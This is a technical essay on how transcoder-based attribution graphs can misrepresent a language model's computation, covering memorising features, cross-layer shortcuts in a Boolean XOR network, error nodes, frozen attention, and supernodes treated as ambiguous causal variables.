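The collider fits only because two effects cancel exactly, but transcoders can reach the right output by a different route without any such coincidence. They have thousands or millions of features, and many settings of their weights give the right outputs on the training text. The sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active, not on how many steps the original computation takes. One feature that detects a particular input and outputs the answer can therefore incur a smaller penalty than three features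 that compute the answer step by step.

### A transcoder that memorises one input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. It uses two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each number in the training data is zero unless a random draw makes it active, in which case it lies anywhere between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns the network's own neurons almost exactly.

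Olah then makes one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again, until it makes up 5% of the data. The transcoder now learns an additional feature that contributes

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output, where λ and b are constants. This feature is active on p and writes p, which is correct because p has no negative entries. The features that would normally handle the first three numbers rotate so that they are no longer active on p. The transcoder therefore needs one active feature for this input, while the original network uses three neurons. But the original does not treat p specially, so the transcoder has memorised something that the original did not.

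A transcoder can be correct on p and wrong on other inputs. For example, let λ = 1 and b = 2, and consider only inputs without negative numbers. Suppose the feature for the first number responds to x₁ − x₂ − x₃ instead of x₁, and the features for the second and third numbers change in the same way. On p, these three features are inactive, the memorising feature has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1, and the output is correct. The output is also correct whenever only one of the three numbers is nonzero. But on (1, 1, 0), no feature is active, and the transcoder outputs (0, 0, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). If such inputs are rare in training, this error adds little to the training loss.

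A transcoder learns memorising features only if its training data repeats an input and its training penalises active features. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determines how much memorisation occurs, so a stronger penalty can make up for less repetition. The measure compares how far a feature's output on the repeated input p extends in the direction of p with that output's largest component. An output of (1, 1, 1) extends √3 ≈ 1.73 in that direction and has a largest component of 1, so it scores 0.73. An ordinary feature that writes (1, 0, 0) scores zero.

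As Olah notes, language models probably memorise some of their training text. A faithful transcoder should then have memorising features too. Such features are therefore hard to interpret in an attribution graph. A feature for a famous quotation may exist because the language model memorised the quotation, or only because the quotation was common in the transcoder's training text.

### Matching Jacobians

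The two mechanisms give the same output on p but respond differently to small changes in the input. With the weights above, raising the first input from 1 to 1.1 changes the original's first three outputs to (1.1, 1, 1). The transcoder gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1), because its one active feature raises all three together. The Jacobians at p therefore differ: each of these outputs depends only on its own input in the original, but equally on all three inputs in the transcoder.

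Olah therefore adds a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖², summed over all entries

Calculating full Jacobians would take a lot of compute, so training multiplies both by a random vector and compares the results, which takes little. Averaged over many random vectors, this is equivalent to comparing the full Jacobians. In the absolute-value problem, the penalty removes the memorising feature, but the features for the first three numbers remain slightly rotated.

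A transcoder might satisfy this penalty without learning the right mechanism. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias can be barely active and still change the Jacobian a lot, while adding little to the output or to a penalty on activation size. Researchers who study adversarial attacks call a similar problem gradient masking. Olah reports that a tanh penalty helps considerably, since it comes closer to counting active features.

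Matching the original network's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, its Jacobian will have one strong component for the active concept and perhaps nine weak ones for the others. A transcoder that reproduced the weak components would be modelling a side effect of sharing neurons. Olah therefore recommends pushing transcoders towards the original's Jacobian without requiring an exact match, and presents the note as preliminary work that deserves low confidence.

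### What matching every layer rules out

Replacement models have less freedom than this example suggests, because they must match the original's activations at every layer, not only its final output. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms. There are many ways to sort a list, but two programs whose memory holds the same contents after every step are probably running the same algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues hope that this requirement, along with varied training text, limits how far the replacement's mechanisms can diverge from the original's.

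Some evidence suggests that having to reproduce a layer's function helps transcoders find the true features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares dictionary methods on a network whose true features are known. The directions in which transcoder features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones. This is well short of a match, but clearly better than the 0.47 for sparse autoencoders, which only have to reconstruct activations.

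The sorting analogy does not fully fit a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT has to reproduce the original model's state after every layer, but the features that write a later state do not have to read the earlier one, because a feature can write to several states at once.

### Two steps that become one

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, exploit this gap. They built a network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. It has two MLP layers, a residual stream and no attention. The first layer detects differences within each pair:

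e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The output i is therefore 1 only if both XORs are true.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features read a, b, c and d, then wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) also reproduced the outputs perfectly, but its second-layer features read the intermediate values, as the original model does.

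A lookup table shows how sparsity can favour the one-step solution. It has one first-layer feature for each of the 12 inputs that activate any of the original's neurons. The feature for a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 computes a − b + c − d, which is 4 on that input and at most 2 on any other. With a threshold of 3, the feature is active only on that input, and it writes 1 to e, g and i. The other 11 features work the same way.

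| Inputs | How many | Neurons active in the original | Lookup features active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither XOR true | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One XOR true | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Both XORs true | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Average over all 16 | | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The lookup table needs 12 features in total instead of five, but fewer are active at a time. It can't rely on cancelling pathways, because the original has none.

The CLT that Lange and colleagues trained used eight features, four for the combinations that make the whole expression true and four that each detect that one XOR is false. The first four are also active on some inputs where the expression is false, and negative contributions from the other features then cancel theirs. This cancellation occurs in the CLT, not in the network it is supposed to explain. At the penalty the researchers chose, about two features were active per input, more than in either column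 of the table, so the shortcut that training found was not the sparsest one.

An intervention on an intermediate value exposes the difference. Let a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, so that both XORs are true. Then e = 1, g = 1 and

i = ReLU(1 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 1

Now set e to 0 in the residual stream between the two layers. The original gives

i = ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0

The CLT still writes 1, because its first-layer features depend only on a, b, c and d, which have not changed. An attribution graph drawn from the CLT would show e as a by-product with no influence on the answer. The usual scores would not reveal the mistake, because reconstruction is perfect, so the error nodes are empty and completeness and the replacement score equal 1.

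A PLT can also make this kind of error, though it has less room to. The inputs a, b, c and d are still in the residual stream when the second layer reads it, so second-layer features could detect the four true combinations directly, without using e, f, g and h. On each true input, one of these four features would be active, the same number as in the faithful solution. The PLT in this experiment did not learn this shortcut, but neither reconstruction nor the number of active features rules it out.

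### Why extra decoders are almost free

Lange and colleagues argue that the CLT training loss encourages such shortcuts in general. Some features must be active in the first layer anyway to reconstruct that layer's output. Once a feature is active, having it also write to later layers adds little to the sparsity penalty, and adds nothing in a TopK CLT, which keeps a fixed number of features active.

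Ameisen and colleagues' penalty is tanh(c × ‖D‖ × activation), where D joins all of a feature's decoder vectors into one. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. D then has length √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, not 4. If c times the activation is 1, the penalty is tanh 2 ≈ 0.96, compared with tanh 1 ≈ 0.76 for a feature that writes to only one layer. Four separate features, one for each layer, would have a total penalty of 4 × 0.76 ≈ 3.05.

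One reason to expect fewer shortcuts in practice is that a shallow network often needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same function. This should matter more in language models than in the Boolean network, which has only 16 inputs. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be infeasible in language models. But a CLT can have millions of features, and the sparsity penalty applies only to those active on the current input.

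### Signs of shortcuts in language models

If CLTs collapse several steps into one, their early layers should have unusually many active features. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with CLTs and PLTs of 10,000 features per layer. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In PLTs trained under matching conditions, the number was similar in every layer.

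*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder pattern in a newer and larger CLT, trained for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base. The CLT activates 360 features per token, and training determines how to divide them among the layers. Between layers 5 and 27, layers that were harder to reconstruct generally received more features (a correlation of 0.85). But layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct, received 13.8, nearly as many as the maximum of 14.4 in layer 16. The last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues consider the early excess consistent with Lange and colleagues' explanation. Still, the middle layers kept a large share of the features, so this CLT did not move most of its computation to the start.

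Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using existing transcoders of both kinds. In the CLT graphs, nearly all of the contribution to the top answer came from features in the first two layers, whereas in the PLT graphs the contribution grew roughly in proportion to depth. The prompts included memorised passages, hand-written examples and random web text. The researchers report using 60 prompts in the method description but 45 in a figure caption.

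These results fit the theory, but an early concentration of features isn't necessarily a mistake. If a concept stays in the residual stream while several layers strengthen it, a CLT is meant to represent it once, at the layer where it first appears. The graph then attributes more to early layers even if nothing is missing. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a feature that really persists can look identical to a shortcut.

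In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) used weights to compare each feature in two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with the most similar neuron in the original model. Features that used their connections to later layers more tended to resemble neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the model and layer. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections do not reflect the original computation. However, a feature that correctly represents the joint work of several layers would not have to resemble a single neuron.

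Both kinds of transcoder may replace a general procedure with many special cases. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition instead show features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues explain that sparse training preserves the information in the activations but not their geometry. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since Ameisen and colleagues regard their addition features as coarse and precise versions of the same trigonometric method.

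### Two explanations of a memorised licence

The MIT licence, which is common in open-source software, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts the final word with almost complete confidence. Lange and colleagues found that PLT and CLT graphs explain this prediction in very different ways.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine. One promotes all forms of "sell", including "sold" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes another verb of that form. The graph suggests that the model applies a general grammatical pattern and adds a small memorised correction. The CLT graph also contains a feature that promotes "sell", and another that responds to the commas in this particular list. These connect mainly to features in the first two layers that identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere,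 so this graph suggests pure memorisation.

To check that the grammar features are general, the researchers generated 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active in the expected places on 11 of the prompts with lists and on none of those without. Reversing the features' contribution, at 0.7 times its normal strength, made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". It had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented, which the model could not have memorised. They found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph.

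The experiment shows that the model has a direction that controls the form of the verb and is not specific to the licence, but it does not show that the model needed this direction to recall "sell". A strong push along a suitable direction can change the answer even if the model was relying on something else. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT could be right and that the PLT may show intermediate steps the model does not take. In a later comment, Lange added that CLTs fail on memorised sequences for reasons the team could not yet explain. This prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how CLTs perform on ordinary text.

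### Whether the route matters if the predictions agree

One reader replied that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about inputs outside the training data, and suggested giving the Boolean network inputs other than 1 and −1. The simple lookup table would fail this test. With a = 1, b = −1, c = 0.5 and d = −1, the original computes e = 1 and g = 0.5, so i = 0.5. The lookup feature for the nearest training input has an activation of 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5. Since an activation of 4 writes 1, it writes 3.5 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.88.

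Lange agrees that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new inputs, but thinks faithfulness requires more. One program might multiply by repeated addition and another by the method children learn in school. Both programs give the same output for every pair of numbers, but an accurate description of how one works would be false of the other.

The reader's standard is enough for forecasting a model's answers, but researchers also use attribution graphs to decide which internal quantities to change. The two multiplication programs would respond differently if someone altered an intermediate result, just as the Boolean network and its CLT do when e is set to 0. A description of the wrong route therefore leads to wrong predictions about interventions, even if it predicts the correct output for every input. The route also matters for knowing whether a model calculates an answer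 or recalls it, because recall may fail on unfamiliar problems.

### What cross-layer features are good for

The ability to write to many layers is also the main advantage of CLTs. It lets them merge chains of features that repeat the same concept, which makes graphs shorter and less fragile. If one feature in the PLT's seven-step Copenhagen path were missing from the dictionary, researchers could not trace the path further back. Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs generally had better replacement scores than PLTs even with the same number of parameters, though PLTs were not dramatically worse.

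In the PLT graph for the Copenhagen example, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features keep strengthening each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model contains the same loop, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful.

Lange and colleagues suggest a way to decide when merging is justified. If several layers independently contribute to the same feature, they act like one large layer, and a single cross-layer feature describes them well. If a later layer transforms an earlier layer's output into something different, the model has taken two steps. Researchers can therefore test a merge by blocking only what passes from the earlier layer to the later one. If this breaks the behaviour, as it does in the Boolean network, the graph needs both steps. Otherwise, one feature is enough.

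Chains of similar features fall between these cases. Each Copenhagen feature in the PLT graph takes input from the one before it, so blocking the connection would weaken the chain. Merging these features still loses little information, because they all represent the same concept. Merging a Copenhagen feature with a Denmark feature loses more, because a reader can no longer see that one leads to the other.

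### Attempts to remove the incentive

Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to add up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of measuring their combined length. A feature that writes to four layers with vectors of length 1 would then count as 4 instead of 2. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, already uses this sum in its loss for crosscoders, which are dictionaries whose features reconstruct several layers at once.

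Jakob Hansen tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. The decoder vectors also varied more in length, which made the penalty harder to tune. The tanh function may explain the disappointing result, because it caps each feature's penalty at 1, however many layers the feature writes to. In the four-layer example, the new penalty would be tanh 4 ≈ 1.00 instead of 0.96, still far below the 3.05 for four separate features. The crosscoder penalty has no such cap because it grows in proportion to the total length of the decoder vectors.

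Another proposal is to limit how many layers a feature can write to. In an 80-layer model, letting each feature write to only five layers would reduce the number of layer-to-layer decoders from 3,240 to about 400. Lindsey and colleagues had already suggested this to save computation. The limit would prevent the longest jumps but not short ones, such as the shortcut in the Boolean network, which spans only two layers.

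A third proposal is to penalise large differences between layers in the number of active features. Zhuo and colleagues tested an extreme version, in which every layer of the Qwen CLT has exactly ten active features. Its average replacement score on 100 prompts was 0.577, compared with 0.617 when training could divide the same total freely among layers. Its reconstruction error was also slightly higher, at 27.6% instead of 27.1%. We can't tell from the replacement scores which CLT is more faithful, because a shortcut that avoids error nodes also raises them. Forcing a layer to have active features also does not ensure that they represent the steps the original model takes in that layer.

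Lange and colleagues also suggest rewarding features whose activity follows the original model's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried a related idea on a per-layer transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, initializing each feature in the direction of a neuron instead of a random direction. After training, 92% of the features still read from a direction similar to a neuron's, compared with 11% after random initialization, and training reached the same loss faster. Two transcoders can therefore fit about equally well with very different features, and the starting point largely determines which ones training finds. Neurons are a good starting point only if they are the units the model computes with. Starting from neurons also doesn't prevent a cross-layer feature from skipping steps, because it constrains what the feature reads, not how far ahead it writes.

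## Variables that are missing or merged

An arrow can also mislead because the graph has the wrong nodes. Causal discovery usually assumes that the analyst has included every common cause of the measured variables, and that each variable is a single quantity, so its effects don't depend on how someone changes it. Attribution graphs may violate both assumptions. The graphs contain error nodes with unknown causes and leave out how attention patterns form, and researchers often merge several features into one node.

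### Hidden common causes

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call a set of variables causally sufficient if no variable outside the set directly causes two variables inside it. Causal sufficiency is a separate assumption from causal faithfulness. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, ties sufficiency to the Markov condition, which he states only for sets of variables without hidden common causes. Two variables can be dependent without an arrow between them if sufficiency fails, whereas a failure of faithfulness can leave them independent despite an arrow.

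A hidden cause can also make a real effect look stronger or weaker than it is, as in the smoking example, where unmeasured causes offset the effect of cigarettes on disease. Spirtes and Scheines point out that in a linear system, any correlation is compatible with any effect size if hidden causes are possible.

The FCI algorithm (short for Fast Causal Inference) allows for them. It starts with the same search for connected variables as PC, as Colombo and Maathuis (2014) note in *Order-Independent Constraint-Based Causal Structure Learning*, but it uses more kinds of mark:

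| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X causes Y, perhaps through other variables |
| X ↔ Y | Neither causes the other, so they share a hidden cause |
| X ○→ Y | Y does not cause X; X may cause Y, they may share a hidden cause, or both |
| X ○–○ Y | The data rule out none of these |

Suppose the sprinkler runs on a timer, independently of the rain. Given data on rain, sprinkler, wet pavement and slippery pavement, FCI returns rain ○→ wet ←○ sprinkler, because something unmeasured could cause both the rain and the wetness. But it draws a definite arrow from wet to slippery, because rain and slipperiness are independent once we know whether the pavement is wet. If only a hidden cause connected wetness and slipperiness, wetness would be a collider, and knowing whether the pavement was wet would make rain and slipperiness dependent.

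FCI still needs causal faithfulness. In the room with the thermostat, it deletes the line between window and temperature, just as PC does, and returns window ○→ heating ←○ temperature. This graph wrongly rules out any effect of the heating on the temperature.

### Error nodes as causes without causes

An error node holds whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, much as the noise term in a structural equation stands for everything the equation leaves out. Causal sufficiency requires the noise terms of different variables to be independent, because a hidden common cause would make them vary together. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph represents them as independent too. But they all come from the same prompt, and an early error can change the input to every later layer.

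Unlike a hidden common cause, an error node does not distort the other edges, because researchers calculate those edges from weights rather than correlations. They also know exactly how much the error node contributes to each later node, but they do not know what it means or where it comes from.

Suppose feature S affects a later feature T by two routes through one MLP. The transcoder reproduces one route, which contributes +3, and misses the other, which contributes −2. The graph shows S contributing +3 and an error node contributing −2, which add up to the correct total of 1. Disabling S in the original model removes both contributions, so T's input falls by 1. In the local replacement model, the error term stays fixed, so T's input falls by 3. If the missed route contributed −4 instead, disabling S would raise T's input in the original model but lower it in the replacement.

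There is evidence that errors have traceable causes. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2025) found that the outputs of earlier layers' dictionaries help reduce the error of a later one. According to Shi and colleagues, the same work also found that a linear function of a layer's activations predicts part of the error, with an average R² between 0.15 and 0.72 depending on the dictionary. Larger dictionaries also tend to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. These results are for sparse autoencoders, but a transcoder's errors are unlikely to be pure noise either.

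Error nodes can block a trace completely. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in scrambled letters and random capitals, for an office macro that searches for passwords, the model refused. Its graph shows refusal features active at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what triggered the refusal. They think the prompt was too unlike the transcoder's training text. Lindsey and colleagues found that error nodes block the important circuits in many other cases. Even with Zhuo and colleagues' CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base, about 38% of the path influence involves error nodes.

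For the refusal, the right answer is "can't tell", a result FCI can return. A reader can see this from the full graph, but less easily from a pruned graph or a simplified diagram that shows only labelled features. An arrow into a feature looks the same whether error nodes supply 5% or 80% of that feature's input. Researchers already average this share over nodes to calculate completeness, so they could print each node's share beside it.

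### What frozen attention leaves out

Other causes are missing because researchers deliberately freeze attention, so the graphs show what information it moved but not why.

Ameisen and colleagues show the problem with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the output. It therefore shows that the model said "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model chose that word over all the others because it had followed "Aunt". Earlier methods could show this in small models, so they concede that their method might be a regression here.

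Suppose the "Sally" token can contribute up to 5 to the answer's logit and receives an attention weight of 0.9, so it contributes 4.5. If replacing the first "Aunt" with another word cut the weight to 0.1, the contribution would fall to 0.5. The first "Aunt" would then be raising the answer's logit by 4 through the attention weight, but the frozen graph would not show this influence.

Their other example is a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but does not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The researchers had to use other means to find three "correct answer" features that play a crucial role.

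### Tracing the attention weights

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to recover some of this. An attention head gives each pair of positions a score, based on the position that is looking for information (the query) and the position it might look at (the key). If the activations at both positions are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

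aᵢ × aⱼ × (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

Here i is a query-side feature, j is a key-side feature, a is an activation, v is a feature's direction, and W is a fixed matrix for that head. Other terms cover biases and reconstruction errors. 100 active features on each side make 10,000 pairs, so the researchers list only the largest.

Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge. Features many layers apart have too many routes between them for this calculation, so they place features at every layer and connect only neighbouring layers. They use sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders because the alternatives they tried led to graphs dominated by error nodes. With sparse autoencoders, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so an edge may describe only a very small change on a single prompt.

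On the "Aunt Sally" text, the attention heads that copy "Sally" respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by moving information from the word "Aunt". When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the key side of the relevant heads, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to alter 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the rest. They suspect that the unaltered heads compensate when they aren't frozen, as in the Hydra effect.

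In the multiple-choice example, the heads attend to tokens with "correct answer" features. Moving these features to another option changed the model's answer. But the trace stops one step earlier in the computation, because error nodes hide how information from the question helps activate these features.

The method also revealed two opposite mechanisms that look the same in frozen graphs. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that lead to the answer receive input from fairly generic features on the word "banana", with no clear difference to explain the two answers. However, different heads carry the input. One group attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Strengthening a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one in the heads' query input was enough to change "Yes" to "No".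 The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

A position's attention weight depends on the other positions' scores as well as its own. If "Sally" scores 3 and the only other position scores 1, "Sally" gets a weight of e³ ÷ (e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88. If the other position's score rises to 3, the weight drops to 0.5, even though "Sally" still scores 3. Kamath and colleagues can look up the other position's score, but they have no automatic way to find which other positions matter.

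Other researchers have replaced attention itself with sparse, more readable units. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined such units with transcoders in a two-layer model and recovered the circuit for copying a repeated sequence, but the model was too limited to show much else. The OpenMOSS team's tool also uses such units. Its graphs for Qwen3-1.7B show them as nodes, each with a list of the feature pairs that direct its attention, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead split the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable parts.

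*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the language model further until it uses far fewer attention connections. Across ten pruned graphs, explaining 90% of the attribution took 16.1 times fewer position pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. The graphs are simpler, but they explain the retrained model, which may not work like the original.

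Many new graphs still leave out attention. For example, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026) builds its graphs with the *circuit-tracer* library and treats attention as constant.

### A sum without a single effect

A graph can also go wrong by treating two variables as one. In Spirtes and Scheines' hypothetical example, researchers find that high cholesterol goes with heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. Unknown to them, total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it:

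| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

If a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium, the risk of heart disease becomes 10% or 80%, depending on whether the treatment changes HDL or LDL. In this population, HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL in 40%, independently of each other, and the overall rate of heart disease is 48%. Setting the total to medium could therefore greatly reduce or greatly increase the risk. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous.

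Observational data give a third heart disease rate, 61%, among people whose total cholesterol is already medium, because more of them have high LDL than high HDL. A randomised trial doesn't solve the problem either. If the drug left patients with high HDL and low LDL, the trial would find a rate of 10%, but its results wouldn't show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol might lead to a rate of 80%.

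The sum can still be a good variable for some purposes. In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease at a medium total is 30%, whichever component is high. Setting the total then has a definite effect on heart disease, but still no definite effect on another disease that only HDL causes.

This favourable case violates causal faithfulness. Once we know the total, its two components add no information about heart disease, but only because two probabilities happen to be equal, not because of the arrows. An analyst who assumed causal faithfulness for the total and its components would have to conclude that the total never has a definite effect. Spirtes and Scheines modify the assumption to allow for such cases. When they also allow for ambiguous interventions, several of their methods' answers change from "no effect" to "can't tell".

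### Supernodes

Published attribution graphs often contain sums of this kind. Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand into "supernodes". The "Digital" supernode in the "DAG" graph contains three features that respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes.

Consider a supernode of two features, P and Q, each with an activation of 4. Someone lowers their total activation from 8 to 4. The effect on a later node depends on the weights and on how the total falls:

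| How the total falls | Weights +1 (P) and −0.5 (Q) | Weights +1 (P) and +0.5 (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Halve both | −1 | −3 |
| Disable P | −4 | −4 |
| Disable Q | +2 | −2 |

When the weights have opposite signs, the supernode has no single effect, just like total cholesterol. Ameisen and colleagues' rule guards against this, since they generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. In the last column, the later node's input falls in every case, but by anything from 2 to 4. The rule therefore determines the direction of the effect but not its size, which would be definite only if both weights were equal.

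The rule also has to hold separately for each later node. Three features that all promote "say D" might have opposite effects on some other output, just as the total in the second version has a definite effect on one disease but not on the other. Some supernodes include features with unrelated meanings, such as one in the Michael Jordan group that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the name.

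Ameisen and colleagues multiply the activation of every member of a group by the same factor, usually −1. This intervention is precise, but it tests only one way of changing the group. The result may not hold for another prompt, where different members are active in different proportions.

Unlike the doctor, researchers know what the supernode contains and can test its members one at a time. It is harder for them to guard against choosing the groups badly. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that reduces the manual work, though a consistent grouping can still combine features with opposite effects.

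### Features that are too narrow or have gaps

Supernodes are necessary partly because transcoders often split one concept into several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. The same step in the model can therefore appear as different nodes in the graphs of different prompts, which makes it hard to check whether a mechanism generalises.

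Splitting can also make one route look like several parallel ones. Lindsey and colleagues describe graphs in which a model looks for a rhyme for "bent" using separate features for words that end in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with dedicated rhyme features. The model may combine several rough rules, or the transcoder may have split one rule into several features, and the features alone don't show which. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Makelov and colleagues for data with exactly two true features, in which a random dictionary of 1,000 features achieved a better training score than the best dictionary of two.

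In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific feature carries its information. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Chanin and colleagues, who studied sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. One feature responds to words that begin with S, but not to "short". A separate feature for "short" responds to that word and also carries the information about its first letter. Disabling this feature lowered the correct letter's score relative to the other letters by more than 6 logits, while disabling any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. Training favours absorption because it penalises two active features more than one.

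A graph for "short" would then have no "begins with S" node, although graphs for most other S words would have one. A reader might conclude that the model uses a special mechanism to spell "short". An experimenter who suppressed the general feature on this word would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept at all.

Choosing a smaller dictionary creates a different problem. A dictionary with too few features tends to merge concepts that often occur together, so one node stands for a mixture whose components nobody has listed, as with total cholesterol. Ameisen and colleagues hope that dictionaries with several levels of detail will help. Some existing designs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, but Shi and colleagues point out that this imposes a hierarchy in advance, whether or not the model uses one.

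## What perturbations, Jacobians and retraining show

Many of the failures described so far don't show up when a local replacement model runs on its own prompt, because the error terms make its activations match the original's. To find them, researchers have to perturb both models and compare the responses, compare how sensitive the two are to small changes, or retrain the transcoder and see which features return.

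### Disturbing both models

Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the 18-layer model at one token position and applied the same perturbation to its local replacement model. They added a random direction to the residual stream, added the direction that a feature responds to, or changed an earlier feature. They compared the resulting changes in the two models' activations at each later layer. One layer after the perturbation, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

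These two figures fit together. Suppose the original's activations change by a vector of length 1, and the replacement's change has length r and a cosine similarity of c with it. The squared error is

1 + r² − 2rc

With c = 0.8 and r = 1, the error is 0.4. The replacement model's change is the right size but points about 37 degrees away from the real change. Predicting no change would give an error of 1, so the replacement model is useful at this distance.

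The errors grow over later layers. The direction of the predicted change gets gradually less accurate, and its size can be far off, especially with larger dictionaries. If the replacement's change were twice as long as the real one, with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the error would be 1 + 4 − 3.2 = 1.8, compared with 1 for predicting no change. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the frozen normalisation denominators, which cannot grow to offset a perturbation that enlarges the residual stream.

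Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had similar cosine similarities. The PLTs' squared error was lower one layer after the disturbance, but in the largest PLTs it grew slightly faster over several layers. If CLT shortcuts were a much bigger problem than the PLTs' own flaws, we might expect a clearer difference in this test. However, averaging over many disturbances could hide shortcuts on particular prompts.

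### What disabling a feature can test

The seemingly more encouraging rank correlation of 0.72 between a graph's influence scores and the effects of disabling features comes from an easier test. Influence has no sign, so Ameisen and colleagues compared it with the absolute size of each effect. The correlation therefore cannot tell us whether the graph correctly shows which features raise others and which lower them.

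Some of the agreement is also nearly automatic because the same vectors determine both a direct edge and the result of testing it. If feature A has an activation of 2 and its decoder vector has an inner product of 1.5 with feature B's encoder vector, the edge from A to B is 3. Disabling A subtracts twice its decoder vector from the residual stream, which lowers B's preactivation by 3 even if the transcoder has learned the wrong mechanism.

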